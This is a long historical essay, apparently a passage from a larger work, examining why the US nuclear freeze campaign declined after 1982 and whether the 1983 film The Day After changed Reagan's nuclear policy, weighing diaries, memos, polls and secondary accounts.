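Most Americans already favoured a freeze when *The Day After* aired in November 1983, so the campaign needed the film to bring in volunteers, donors and committed voters. Surveys of viewers cannot show whether it did, because they mostly asked about opinions and intentions. The campaign's history is a better guide. The campaign had already passed its peak, having held its biggest rally seventeen months before the broadcast and won its ballot victories a year before.

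### A demand most people already agreed with

Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst who ran a small research institute in Massachusetts, proposed a freeze to a meeting of peace activists in December 1979. Several of their organisations were already asking the United States alone to stop making nuclear weapons. Forsberg told them that if they asked both superpowers to stop, most Americans would agree. Her institute and three peace groups published her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in April 1980. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg and a colleague also drew up a plan to run until 1984. The campaign would win over peace organisations first, then the large interest groups, then Middle America, and only after that take the issue into elections.

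Activists in western Massachusetts put a nuclear freeze on the local ballot in November 1980, and it won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted on it. Ronald Reagan, who was promising an arms build-up, won the presidency on the same day. The freeze passed in 30 of the 33 communities he carried in the region, according to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, a study of the campaign based on White House files.

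The organisers worked to keep the campaign respectable. They turned down office space offered by East Coast peace groups and put the headquarters in St Louis. The first national coordinator, Randy Kehler, had been a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War, but Wittner describes him as clean-cut and anxious to stay in the mainstream.

Forsberg was right about the public. In a Gallup poll of June 1981, 72% of Americans said they would favour an agreement with the Soviet Union to build no more nuclear weapons. Few of them can have got the idea from the campaign, because nine months later, after it had grown a great deal, 43% of people in a *Newsweek* poll still had not heard of it. Kemper argues in *More Than a FREEZE* that the campaign gathered several existing fears into one demand that was easy to understand, rather than growing out of a general change in attitudes to nuclear weapons.

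### The peak in 1982

Those fears grew during Reagan's first year, when he said that a nuclear war might stay limited to Europe and his officials talked of surviving one. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings voted for a freeze. On 12 June, nearly a million people rallied in New York in what was then the country's largest political demonstration, although Overpeck more cautiously puts the crowd at hundreds of thousands. The campaign also delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions at the United Nations.

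That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. It won in every state but Arizona, and in all but three of the cities and counties. Maar writes that more than a third of the electorate voted on it, but that figure is too high. Wittner writes that the referendums covered about a third, meaning that these voters had the question on their ballots. Santese (2023), in *The SDI*, gives the campaign's own count of 19.2 million votes, about 60% of them in favour. The campaign called this a quarter of the electorate, which implies an electorate of 77 million, fewer than half of all American adults. About one in nine adults voted on the freeze. It was still the closest the country had come to a national referendum on nuclear weapons.

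California was the closest of the big contests, with the freeze measure passing by 52% to 48%. Volunteers collected more than 700,000 valid signatures, about twice the number they needed, and raised money by selling a "Freeze Bar" ice lolly on the beaches. Harold Willens, a millionaire who paid much of the cost, ran the campaign like a business from Los Angeles and spent about $2 million on advertisements. In one, Paul Newman and Jack Lemmon play poker with matches while ignoring the petrol on the floor. Some activists thought the money was poorly spent. One told the journalist Paul Loeb that it had not built a network that could produce a hundred letters at a moment's notice.

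### In Congress

Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in March 1982, and newspapers that had largely ignored the American campaign began to cover it. The House of Representatives rejected its version that August by 204 votes to 202. After the autumn elections brought in more Democrats, the House debated a new resolution for more than 40 hours and passed it in May 1983 with 278 votes. The Senate, where Republicans had a majority, rejected a similar resolution later that year.

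Some signs of support kept growing after that. At the end of 1982, 275 city governments had passed freeze resolutions, and by November 1983 more than 370 had endorsed the freeze. Patrick Caddell, a leading pollster, wrote in October 1983 that no cause on the left or the right could match the number of people the campaign had activated. But a council could endorse the freeze in one evening. The rally and the petitions had taken far more work from far more people, and the campaign did nothing on that scale in 1983.

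By the time *The Day After* aired, the freeze campaign had already won the votes it was likely to win. It had no bill before Congress with a realistic chance of passing, and the next national election was a year away.

### What the organisers did with the film

The campaign's leaders still treated the broadcast as their best opportunity. From late summer the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign planned for it with the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) and Physicians for Social Responsibility. Overpeck describes kits for local organisers and a speaker's manual for members who had never faced a reporter. The manual included a plot summary, notes on the film's scientific and political references, and advice to write down "good quotes" beforehand about how people could help stop the arms race. Its first page carried a notice that concerned citizens with no connection to ABC had produced it.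 The deputy director of Ground Zero suggested using the American flag at events so that peace work would look less unpatriotic.

New groups formed around the film. Let Lawrence Live held a candlelight vigil of more than 500 people in Lawrence, the Kansas city that the film destroys. The Day Before, founded by a psychotherapist and a scholar of religion, wanted to turn people's numbness and despair into political energy. According to TIME's *The Nightmare Comes Home*, it planned seminars in more than 100 cities with the help of 17 national anti-nuclear groups. A third new group licensed the phone number 800-NUCLEAR from an entrepreneur who had reserved it as a business venture. The group meant to advertise the line during the film, but ABC refused to run the commercial then or for 48 hours afterwards, when viewers were likeliest to call.

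Doctors did much of the talking, with members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appearing on more than 150 television and more than 100 radio programmes around the day of the broadcast. Supporters of the president's policy were also active. Maar cites a memo in which David Gergen of the White House reported that, the morning after the broadcast, a conservative lobbying group called Citizens for America had held 110 press conferences backing the policy. Another group offered its own film, which at least 40 television stations were to show. Many people who heard a freeze campaigner that week must also have heard a reply.

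### Counting the response

Nearly all the surviving figures are counts of telephone calls. ABC received 1,075 calls straight after the film, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Citizens, scientists, US officials respond to 'The Day After'*. Of these, 662 supported the film, 393 objected to it and 20 asked for more information. ABC received about one call for every 93,000 viewers, and people who ring a network to praise or criticise a film are a poor guide to the rest of the audience.

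The requests for information that anti-nuclear groups received were more encouraging for the campaign, though people who ask for a leaflet may never attend a meeting. Overpeck describes how the group set up 800-NUCLEAR but does not say how many people used it.

The White House took so many calls about *The Day After* that its operators needed a day to count them. It had prepared a form for the calls, preserved in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Telephone Call Tally Sheets (Comments)* (1983). Volunteers thanked each caller, said that nothing was more important to the president than preventing nuclear war, and asked whether he was on the right track in trying to reduce nuclear weapons. They could then record the caller as supporting his efforts, as frightened by the film, or as opposed to both nuclear war and the president. The form had no box for people who wanted a freeze. A caller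 who admired Reagan and wanted a freeze, as many Americans did, would have been counted as a supporter of his policy.

The campaigners' own reports are more hopeful but vaguer. Physicians for Social Responsibility wrote, without citing any research, that more people seemed to want to learn about the issue and take part. CANDIS, a Canadian peace group, reported many calls on the Monday after the film. According to the account in Peace Magazine (1983), callers had often been thinking about the subject for a long time without acting, and others had not known whom to call. If those callers were typical, the film prompted existing sympathisers to act but did not create new ones. That fits the surveys, which found that more people intended to act but few changed their views.

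Records of membership, donations and attendance from the months before and after November 1983 would be much better evidence. Without them, we can't rule out that the film brought in thousands of recruits, but too few to stop the campaign's decline.

### Support did not fall

The freeze campaign shrank while most Americans still supported a freeze. Support averaged 72% across five polls in 1983, almost the same as in six polls in 1982. In a May 1984 survey that Kemper cites, more than 80% of Americans wanted the superpowers to agree to stop making nuclear weapons, even though 85% thought the Soviet Union hostile and untrustworthy. The survey's wording differed from the usual freeze question, so the higher figure doesn't prove that support had grown, but it makes a collapse in support unlikely.

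This weakens any explanation that depends on the public changing its mind. Maar, for example, writes that enthusiasm for a freeze began to wane after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner in September 1983. A yearly average could hide a brief dip that autumn, but there was no sign of one by the following spring. The better explanations concern politicians, activists and the news, or how much the issue mattered to the freeze's supporters.

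### A resolution that stopped nothing

Maar puts part of the blame on Congress. Forsberg and her colleagues had asked for an immediate freeze, but the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution asked the two governments to "decide when and how" to achieve one, and the House's 1983 version did not bind the president. Later in the month the House passed it, Congress released $625 million for the MX, a ten-warhead missile that a freeze would have stopped and that Congress had refused to fund five months earlier. Maar concludes that many members liked the idea of a freeze but were not committed to it.

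The political scientist David Meyer, whose book *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) is one of Kemper's main sources, similarly argues that the alliance with national politicians put the freeze on the front pages, but in a "stripped-down version" that had lost the meaning its first supporters intended.

The MX vote is strong evidence that the resolution changed little in Congress. It is weaker evidence that the resolution caused the movement's decline, because the vague wording dates from March 1982 and evidently did not keep activists away from the New York rally and the referendums that followed. The wording may have hurt the movement only after the House passed the resolution, when activists no longer had that vote to work for and could see that winning it had not stopped any missiles.

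### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983, a week after the House opened its second debate on the freeze, Reagan proposed a research programme to build a defence against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press called Star Wars. He said it could make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" and open the way to eliminating them. Maar suggests that the freeze campaign may never have recovered from the proposal. Some of Reagan's allies had hoped for that result. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended the technology to him in 1982 as a reply to the freeze, and a writer at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, predicted that a missile shield would turn the movement "inside out".

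Support for a freeze did not fall after the SDI speech, as it should have if SDI worked by winning over people who favoured a freeze. The House also passed a freeze resolution six weeks after the speech, with 76 more votes in favour than the year before, though new Democratic members account for part of the increase.

Polls on SDI give little reason to expect a mass conversion. *Public Attitudes Towards Active Defense* (Graham, 1986) collected 46 national polls from 1981 to 1985. As many as 75% of people supported the idea when a question emphasised defence, but most rejected it when a question emphasised cost or nuclear weapons. About 70% had heard of the programme, but no more than a quarter followed the debate closely. People also thought it would speed up the arms race. About three-quarters of Americans wrongly believed that the country already had a fairly effective defence against nuclear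 weapons, so a promise to build one may have impressed them less than Reagan's advisers expected.

Santese argues that SDI could hurt the freeze campaign without persuading anyone, by making the organisers' job harder. They could protest against the MX or the Pershing II because these were real weapons with deployment dates. SDI was only research, and the freeze leaders found it so hard to rally people against it that they just added a few paragraphs to their fact sheets and held no public events on it. Reagan was also now talking about abolishing nuclear weapons, which made a freeze sound timid.

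As evidence that Reagan had redefined the issue, Santese points out that Gallup last asked about the freeze in September 1984 and then asked about SDI instead. Pollsters follow the news, but they also drop questions when the answers stop changing, and the answers on the freeze had hardly changed in two years. The freeze campaign's failure to organise against SDI is better evidence for her argument, because it shows that activity declined as well as attention.

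### The White House campaign

The administration had worked against the freeze for a year before Reagan proposed SDI. Robert McFarlane, who later became national security adviser, told Wittner that officials had planned "a huge effort". He chaired a group from the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and other agencies, whose members travelled the country speaking against the freeze. In Wisconsin, the first state to vote on the freeze, the White House lobbied the governor and placed newspaper articles.

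Officials disagreed about whether to attack the movement or borrow from it. One aide advised against deriding people whose beliefs might rest on moral grounds, and another wanted to adopt the word "freeze" itself. Reagan expressed sympathy with people who feared nuclear war, but in November 1982 he said that foreign agents had helped instigate the campaign. Asked for evidence, he cited two articles in *Reader's Digest* and a congressional report. The chairman of the committee that issued the report replied that the FBI and CIA had found no evidence that the Soviets directed the movement.

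The accusation may still have hurt. In a poll for TIME that December, 39% of registered voters agreed that foreign Communists had duped the movement's leaders. The share who saw the movement as a genuine grass-roots drive fell from 38% in June to 32%, a drop only slightly larger than the poll's 4.5-point margin of error for such comparisons. The poll's other changes were larger. The share who thought the country already had enough nuclear weapons fell from 71% in October to 59% in December.

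The White House was therefore already making some progress before the SDI speech. But voters in eight states had approved the freeze only a month before the poll, and support stayed as high in 1983. Reagan seems to have damaged the campaigners' reputation more than support for their proposal. That could have hurt recruitment, since people who wanted a freeze might still hesitate to join a group whose leaders they suspected of being dupes.

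Over a longer period, opinion on arms moved against Reagan. In polls by CBS and the *New York Times*, support for higher military spending fell from 61% in 1981 to 16% in 1985, according to Jonathan Schell's *Remembering June 12* (The Nation, 2007). Schell, whose book *The Fate of the Earth* had frightened many readers about nuclear war in 1982, credits the movement with much of this fall. But the build-up itself probably explains a good part of it, because people who wanted more spending in 1981 had got it by 1985.

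### The election of 1984

Meyer's account of how the election weakened the campaign best fits the date of its decline. He argues that by the end of 1984 the campaign had used up its money and volunteers on the presidential race, and that it could not regain momentum after Reagan won. That year was also the last in the plan that Forsberg had helped to write in 1980, which ended with electoral politics. The organisers seem to have had no comparable plan for what to do if they lost.

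Freeze supporters backed Walter Mondale in 1984, but he was a poor test of the idea. Although he supported the freeze and the Democrats put it in their platform, the party also backed new land-based and submarine missiles and the American missiles going into Europe. Mondale never made arms control the main issue, and he lost 49 of the 50 states.

After the defeat, the campaign shrank much faster than the wider peace movement. In 1986 some 500 American peace organisations had budgets of more than $30,000. Some lobbied for arms control, others opposed American policy in Central America, and others promoted non-violence. Activists went on holding protests and classes, but without a shared slogan. In 1987 the freeze campaign merged with SANE. The activists' continued work on related causes supports Meyer's view that the campaign ran out of resources and direction, since one would expect fewer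 of them to have kept working if they had simply stopped caring.

### News coverage and partial success

Wittner blames part of the decline on a rapid fall in news coverage after 1983. Coverage had helped the movement rise, but the national press took notice only when Kennedy and Hatfield brought the freeze to Congress. Reporters probably lost interest once Congress had finished with it, so the loss of coverage was probably in part a result of the campaign's defeats, though it would then have made recruiting harder.

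Kemper suggests that the freeze lost its news value as a treaty between the superpowers came closer. This may be true of the later 1980s, but it can't explain a loss of news value in 1984, because the Soviets had walked out of the missile talks in November 1983 and serious negotiations did not resume until 1985.

The timing complicates the idea that the movement faded because it had partly won, since the two superpowers agreed to remove their medium-range missiles only in 1987, well after the freeze campaign had lost momentum. Schell says the movement "became a victim of its own success" because public pressure pushed Reagan back into arms talks and towards SDI. Wittner also thinks the campaign achieved far more than its defeats suggest.

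Reagan's words had changed much earlier. In April 1982, a month after the freeze resolution reached Congress, he began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and in May he announced a proposal to cut long-range missiles. The administration had even taken one of its slogans from protesters. Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration of Ronald Reagan* recounts that the State Department official Richard Burt told the British activist Mary Kaldor that the "zero option", an offer to cancel the new American missiles in Europe if the Soviets removed theirs, had come from her movement's banners. Several officials later said they had chosen it because they expected Moscow to refuse.

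If success weakened the movement before 1985, it did so by reassuring people, since there was not yet any agreement. A worried voter who heard the president denounce nuclear war and propose deep cuts might reasonably have decided that he no longer needed to march. Powell's polls fit this explanation, since the fear that war was close peaked in 1982 and was already declining when *The Day After* aired. But that fear could also have declined because the war people expected had not come. Schell himself thought the reasons for the movement's decline "possibly unknowable".

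### Wide support, low priority

Many of these explanations depend on the fact that most people who favoured a freeze did not care about it enough to change how they voted. The campaign's own victories show this. In western Massachusetts in 1980, most towns that voted for Reagan also voted for a freeze. Two years later Californians passed the freeze referendum and, on the same day, elected Pete Wilson to the Senate. Wilson opposed the measure, and the Democrat he defeated, Governor Jerry Brown, supported it.

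Suppose that 72 of 100 voters in a district favour a freeze and 20 oppose it, but only six of the supporters and four of the opponents would switch candidates over it. A congressman who votes against the freeze loses six votes and keeps four, which leaves him two votes worse off than if he had supported it. If he votes for a nonbinding freeze resolution and then for the MX missile, he may lose only the one or two people who notice the contradiction. A slim majority of voters in the TIME poll opposed producing the MX, and Congress funded it anyway, which suggests that he could take the risk.

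Support was also conditional. J. Michael Hogan and Ted Smith, who reviewed the polls in 1991, found that people backed a freeze only if the Soviets joined it. High support also depended on confidence that inspectors could verify a freeze and on the belief that the two arsenals were about equal. The administration attacked the freeze on these points, which gave wavering supporters a reason to leave the matter to the president.

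The issue's low priority cannot explain the fade by itself, because it was also a low priority during the rise. The campaign did well in 1982 because it asked people who mildly agreed with it to do small things, such as sign a petition or mark a ballot they were already filling in. It also helped that activists were willing to organise this and that the year's news was frightening. Once the activists were exhausted and the fear had eased, people still mildly agreed, but nobody was asking them to act on it.

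Vivid warnings seemed to do more for the movement in 1982 than in 1983, perhaps because frightened people had more ways to act on them. In April 1982 Ground Zero organised a week of talks, films and vigils in 650 communities about the effects of nuclear war. Petitions for the autumn referendums were circulating and the New York rally was two months away, so people could sign a petition or join the rally. *The Day After* reached far more people in 1983, but by then the Senate had voted on the freeze and the petition drives were over.

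## Whether the film changed Reagan's policy

*The Day After* came too late to help the freeze campaign much, but many writers credit it with changing Ronald Reagan's policy. Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David on 10 October 1983, nearly six weeks before its broadcast. In December 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Under it the two countries destroyed more than 2,500 missiles, including the Pershing IIs that had reached West Germany within days of the broadcast. In these writers' account, the film shocked Reagan, he changed his mind about nuclear war, and the treaty followed.

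### Craig's case

David Craig, who produced television films before he became an academic, makes the fullest argument that the film changed Reagan's policy, in a book and a shorter essay. In *How a TV Show Changed the Cold War*, Craig (2023) says he thinks Reagan had privately wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along and that his staff hid this for political reasons. In his account, Reagan's speeches and policy changed after the shocks of autumn 1983, which included the film. Craig told Lowry, in *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together*, that the film "finally gave Reagan the license to come out as a nuclear abolitionist".

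Craig's argument is stronger than the one that Nicholas Meyer, the film's director, prefers. In *Twelve Words That Changed My Life*, Meyer accepts that surveys found no change in the public but claims that the film changed the president's mind. He says Reagan had come to power believing in a "winnable" nuclear war. But Reagan had been saying since April 1982, eighteen months before he saw the film, that a nuclear war could not be won. Craig's argument is consistent with this, because it requires only that the film made Reagan more ready to act on a belief he already held.

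Craig has some good evidence. Reagan asked to see the film over his chief of staff's objections, and wrote afterwards that it had depressed him. Meyer told The Outline that Reagan's biographer Edmund Morris had also described the president's low mood after the screening. Reagan was a former actor who often explained the world through films, so a film may have affected him in a way that a staff paper could not.

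The timing is the best evidence for Craig's view. Reagan's tone towards Moscow had softened by January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power in March 1985. Gorbachev often gets the credit for ending the arms race, but something else must explain that earlier change, as the political scientist Beth Fischer pointed out in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997). The events of autumn 1983 are the obvious place to look.

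### What Reagan wrote about it

Reagan (1983), in his *Diary Entry* for 10 October, called the film "powerfully done" and "very effective" and said it "left me greatly depressed". He noted that ABC had sold none of its 25 advertising spots and that he could see why. He couldn't say whether the film would help the "anti nukes". His own reaction was that the country had to do everything it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war.

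The film affected Reagan's mood, but he took it as support for the policy he already had. Most viewers surveyed also felt worse about nuclear war but wanted the same things from the government as before.

Many later accounts quote only the first half of the entry, or replace Reagan's words with stronger ones. *Immerse yourself in a movie that changed the world* (Spinazze, 2018) says he wrote that the film changed his mind about the direction of nuclear policy. The Arms Control Association's review of Craig's book, *Apocalypse Television*, says he wrote that he was "deeply affected". Neither statement is in the entry. Gizmodo, which quotes the diary at length, concludes that Reagan thought the film vindicated his tough line on the Soviets. That is closer to what he wrote, but it probably makes him sound more pleased than he was, since he described himself as "greatly depressed".

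Reagan wrote about the film in his memoir, *An American Life* (1990). As Overpeck summarises the passage, the film showed him that nobody could win a nuclear war. When he realised that people in the American and Soviet armed forces thought otherwise, he ordered faster work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, which he had announced seven months before he saw the film. He also continued to insist on the new missiles in Europe, which he thought would push the Soviets back to the negotiating table. Overpeck concludes that the film had "no immediately noticeable impact" on his foreign policy.

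Reagan's memoir is weaker evidence than his diary because he wrote it after the treaty, when he had good reason to present himself as having always moved towards disarmament. Even so, the policies he linked to the film were missile defence and the deployments.

### The wrong dates

Some accounts say that Reagan saw the film on 5 November, but in his diary he described the film he watched at Camp David that evening as nearly pornographic and embarrassing. GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) counts him among the people who tuned in to the ABC broadcast on 20 November, and The Week's *The Soviet War Scare of 1983* says he watched "along with millions of Americans". The film he mentions in his diary for that day is *Robin Hood*, with Errol Flynn, which he watched in the afternoon. He may have watched the broadcast as well, but it could hardly have shocked him.

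The date Reagan saw the film matters because it changes which event could have influenced which. He saw it more than five weeks before a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war, which left time for the film to affect how he heard the generals, but also time for its effect to fade. The mistaken date of 5 November puts the film, the briefing and a NATO nuclear exercise in the same fortnight, making them look like a single shock.

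### The entry for 18 November

Two days before the broadcast, Reagan wrote a diary entry that mentions nearly everything in dispute. He described "a most sobering experience" in the White House situation room, where the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General John Vessey, briefed him on the complete plan for a nuclear war. He had also talked with the secretary of state, George Shultz, about setting up a small group of Soviet experts to help open channels to Moscow. He thought the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should tell them, without being soft, that nobody intended to attack them. He also called the ABC film "anti-nuke" propaganda and wrote that "we're going to take it over" and present it as a reason to continue existing policy.

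Craig connects the briefing to the film, quoting Reagan as saying that the briefing was a most sobering experience and that its sequence of events paralleled those in the ABC film. Reagan's diary contains only the first remark. The comparison with the film comes from his memoir, written years later. The film did not prompt the briefing either, since Reagan noted that he had asked for the plan in October 1981 and that the chiefs had worked on it for two years.

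The film may still have made the briefing more disturbing to Reagan. According to The Week, officials told him that even a "winnable" war would kill at least 60 million people, and having recently seen Kansas City destroyed on screen might have made that number easier to picture. This is probably the best version of the claim that the film influenced him. But when he wrote about the briefing and the film on the same day, he didn't connect them. He called the briefing sobering and the film propaganda.

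The newest idea in the entry is that the Soviets were afraid. The film is no obvious source for it, since it follows Midwesterners and shows the Soviets only in news reports. The war scare of that autumn is a more likely source. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, reported that Soviet leaders feared an attack. In early November NATO ran Able Archer 83, an exercise that simulated the steps leading to nuclear war, and some Soviet officials may have taken it for the real thing. *Lessons from Reagan's 1983 war scare* (Bangor Daily News, 2013) credits the scare with leading Reagan to conclude, as he said in his diary and memoir, that Soviet leaders might fear the West more than he had realised. It is uncertain how much he had heard about the exercise by 18 November, and he could have picked up the general idea from Shultz or his intelligence reports. Either way, the idea that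 led him towards talking to Moscow did not come from the film.

### From the missiles to the treaty

The Pershing II deployment went ahead on schedule in the week of the broadcast, as Craig acknowledges. This does not prove that the film had no effect, because NATO had agreed on the missiles in 1979 and the West German government had risked a good deal by accepting them. A president who had changed his mind in October would have found it very hard to cancel them in November. The deployment is better evidence of what Reagan wanted when combined with his memoir, in which he still defended it.

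People who see a reversal in Reagan's policy usually cite his speech of 16 January 1984. He called for dialogue with the Soviet Union, spoke of wanting to see nuclear weapons disappear, and imagined an ordinary Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, sheltering from the rain with an American couple and talking about their children. Craig attributes the change of tone that winter to the autumn's events. But Reagan also had other reasons. The new missiles were in place, so he could offer talks without seeming to have backed down. Shultz had been pressing for contacts, and the presidential election was ten months away. Most of these reasons would have applied even if ABC had never made the film.

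Reagan did not keep to the new tone all the time. In August 1984, while preparing for a radio address, he joked to the people in the room that he had outlawed Russia and that "we begin bombing in five minutes". He did not know that the remark would leak, and it is not evidence about his policy. But one would not expect it from a man whom a film about nuclear war had transformed ten months earlier.

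Craig also mentions a fax link added to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed on it in July 1984, which fits his timeline, but Reagan had proposed it in May 1983, before he saw the film.

The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles is harder still to credit to the film. Its central idea was the "zero option", which Reagan had proposed in November 1981, two years before the broadcast. The Soviets refused it and left the talks three days after the film aired, but they were the side that later changed position. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev and Reagan discussed very deep cuts but parted without an agreement because Gorbachev insisted on limits to missile defence. In February 1987 he stopped making a deal on medium-range missiles conditional on those limits, and the two men signed the treaty in Washington that December. Meyer writes that Reagan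 signed it in Iceland, which leaves out the fourteen months between the summit and the signing, when Gorbachev made the decisive concession.

By timing alone, one could tell the same story about Gorbachev. Soviet television showed *The Day After* in 1987, the year of the treaty.

Meyer hoped that the film would stop Reagan from winning re-election, according to Lawfare's *The Chatter Podcast*. If Reagan had reacted as the film's makers wanted and cancelled the Pershings in 1983, he would have had far less to trade for the Soviet missiles in 1987, and the treaty might have looked quite different. Whether the deployments persuaded Moscow to make a deal is a separate question, and historians who emphasise Gorbachev's own reasons for wanting one would dispute that they did.

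The film may also have influenced Reagan indirectly, by frightening the public, who then put pressure on him. Dawkins (2021), in *The Pragmatic Interplay Between Media and Political Policy*, argues that public anxiety reached the White House and produced "real-time rapid changes" in policy. But the surveys found little change in what the public wanted, and the one clear shift on the night of the broadcast favoured Reagan. He was certainly under pressure from public opinion, but that pressure dates from the freeze campaign of 1982, before the film aired.

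### How the White House used the film

Officials responded to the film mostly by trying to control what people concluded from it. In a memo of 3 November to Reagan's counsellor Edwin Meese, Kevin Hopkins, director of the White House Office of Policy Information, recommended a stance that would limit the damage or "take advantage of the film" to promote the administration's security policy. The memo is in the Reagan Library folder.

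Hopkins wanted the president to speak on national television for five minutes immediately before the film, when he would reach nearly everyone about to watch. A speech earlier in the week might enlarge the film's audience. In the draft Hopkins attached, Reagan would tell viewers that the film was horrifying because nuclear war was horrifying, and that they must not let the horror turn into helplessness. He would describe his proposals for cutting long-range missiles and removing medium-range ones from Europe, and blame the Soviets for rejecting them while adding a warhead a week. He would explain why a freeze could not prevent the events in the film, offer missile defence as a longer-term hope, and finish with the need for a strong deterrent.

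Reagan did not give the speech, but the draft is a useful record of what the film meant to his staff. It contains no new policy. Hopkins also advised Meese that he and the president should see the film if they had not already, so 24 days after the Camp David screening, the official in charge of policy information did not know that Reagan had watched it. If the film had made Reagan rethink his policy, this was not yet general knowledge in the White House.

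With the memo, Hopkins sent a draft newspaper article telling conservatives not to dwell on the film's weak dialogue and disjointed plot, attack ABC for showing it, deny that nuclear war was possible, or quarrel with scientists over how bad it would be. He also gave them an alternative plot, in which Reagan unilaterally freezes American weapons and cancels the Pershings on the day after the broadcast. The freeze emboldens the Soviets to close off West Berlin, as they do in the film, and leads to the same war.

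One passage gives Craig some support. Hopkins thought the film was a chance to put the question of whether a nuclear war was winnable behind them "once and for all", since such a war plainly was not. Officials had caused the president a good deal of trouble by talking about survival, shovels and limited war. The film may have made that talk harder to repeat, which would be a real effect on what the administration said, though not on which weapons it bought.

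*A chance for a propaganda coup* (Hänni, 2016) describes a similar approach by the administration. The White House avoided attacking the film or its producers in public, worked with private conservative groups, and moved the debate from the horrors of nuclear war to how to prevent one. Hänni judges the effort a success. It probably did change the subject, but opinion on policy was so stable that it is hard to say it won anybody over.

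Shultz's interview after the broadcast was the most visible part of this effort. The administration had also considered Weinberger for the interview. Speaking from his living room, Shultz told viewers that the only reason for having nuclear weapons was to see that nobody used them, and that the president wanted fewer of them. Overpeck points out that the administration was trying to modernise and enlarge the arsenal. MERIP's *From the Editors* (1983), an editorial in a left-wing magazine on the Middle East, judged that Shultz had failed. It described his "groggy speech and ashen demeanor" and suggested that viewers may have found Washington's real response more frightening than the film.

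There are also stories that Reagan tried to stop the broadcast. Lowry mentions reports that Reagan, during a game of golf, asked ABC's chairman, Leonard Goldenson, to "bury the movie". Overpeck, writing a decade earlier, found no credible evidence for the rumour that the administration had pressed the network to cancel it. If the golf story is true, it would show that Reagan took the film seriously as a political threat, but not that he agreed with it.

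### The telegram

The best-known evidence of the film's influence is a telegram. In 2003 Meyer told the *Lawrence Journal-World*, the newspaper of the city destroyed in the film, that Reagan's administration had sent it to him when the president signed the missile agreement with Gorbachev at Reykjavik. It read, "Don't think your movie didn't have any part of this, because it did." In later versions of the story, Reagan himself sent it.

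The telegram story was doubtful from the start, since nobody signed a missile agreement at Reykjavik. In a 2010 interview Meyer called the telegram a myth, although he had told the story himself seven years earlier. He said the sentiment came from a letter a friend had written to him, and he guessed that the story grew out of editing notes the White House sent him during production, which may have been a joke. People still repeat the story partly because it includes a statement from someone in the government that the film led to the treaty, which the diary does not.

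People who make films about nuclear war have an obvious interest in the story that *The Day After* influenced Reagan. In 2026 the maker of a new one wrote in Jewish World Review that *The Day After* had shifted Reagan's views on whether a nuclear war was winnable, and argued that the new film could help the public understand the arms race. That interest does not make the claim false, but it helps explain why the claim spreads more easily than the second half of the diary entry.

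### WarGames

The evidence of influence on Reagan is stronger for another 1983 film, *WarGames*, which opened on 3 June. In it, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. One of the writers, Lawrence Lasker, was a family friend of Reagan's. After watching the film, Reagan discussed its plot with members of Congress and his advisers, and asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether it could happen. Within about a week they answered that the premise was technically possible. In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, the first presidential directive on computer security.

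This case is easier to trace because Reagan asked a question he probably would not have asked without the film, officials had to answer it, and the policy that emerged dealt with the same subject. With *The Day After*, the evidence is Reagan's mood in October and a treaty four years later, and the steps in between have other explanations.

The *WarGames* story also has limits as evidence that a film changed policy. Government specialists had worried about the security of shared computers since the late 1960s. In 1983 a centre within the National Security Agency published criteria for judging whether a computer system was secure, and these must have been in preparation well before Reagan saw the film. His question most likely gave a push to people who already had a plan, and some directive would probably have come eventually without it.

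It was also easier for a film to influence policy on military computer security. Reagan had no settled view on the subject, few people outside the government had an opinion, and the directive didn't need any foreign power's agreement. On nuclear weapons, Reagan had held firm views for years, his allies had commitments, and any treaty needed Moscow's agreement.

Reagan also saw some 350 films at Camp David alone, according to a count cited in Hertzberg's review of *An American Life*. That is three to four a month over eight years, and he saw several more each month at the White House, so almost anything he decided came within a few weeks of his seeing a film. Few of the films were about nuclear war, which makes *The Day After* a more plausible influence than most. Still, The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* quotes the historian Luc-André Brunet on the "tendency to think" that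 a former actor must have been especially open to the film's influence, and that assumption can lead people to mistake a coincidence for a cause.

To show that the film changed Reagan's policy, a historian would want something Reagan wrote or ordered soon after 10 October that departed from his earlier position and dealt with what the film depicts, such as an order to revise the war plan to spare cities or a note in which he asked whether the Pershings were worth the risk. The closest known document is the memo in which Hopkins asked Reagan to defend his own policy.

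## Whether repeated catastrophe warnings wear people out

Attention to nuclear war faded within weeks of *The Day After*, and the freeze campaign shrank while most Americans still wanted a freeze. Campaigners and journalists often explain such declines by saying that people tire of being frightened, which is usually called apocalypse fatigue. If they are right, a warning will have less effect on an audience that has already heard many others.

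### A phrase with an explanation built in

The earliest example of the phrase "apocalypse fatigue" in Word Spy, an online dictionary of new words, comes from a CNN discussion in February 1992. Pat Michaels, a climate scientist who thought environmental warnings were overblown, complained of "science by press release" and said that each new pronouncement had to be hyped more than the last. The phrase became popular after Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger, two environmental writers critical of their own movement, used it in the title of a 2009 paper about losing the public on climate change.

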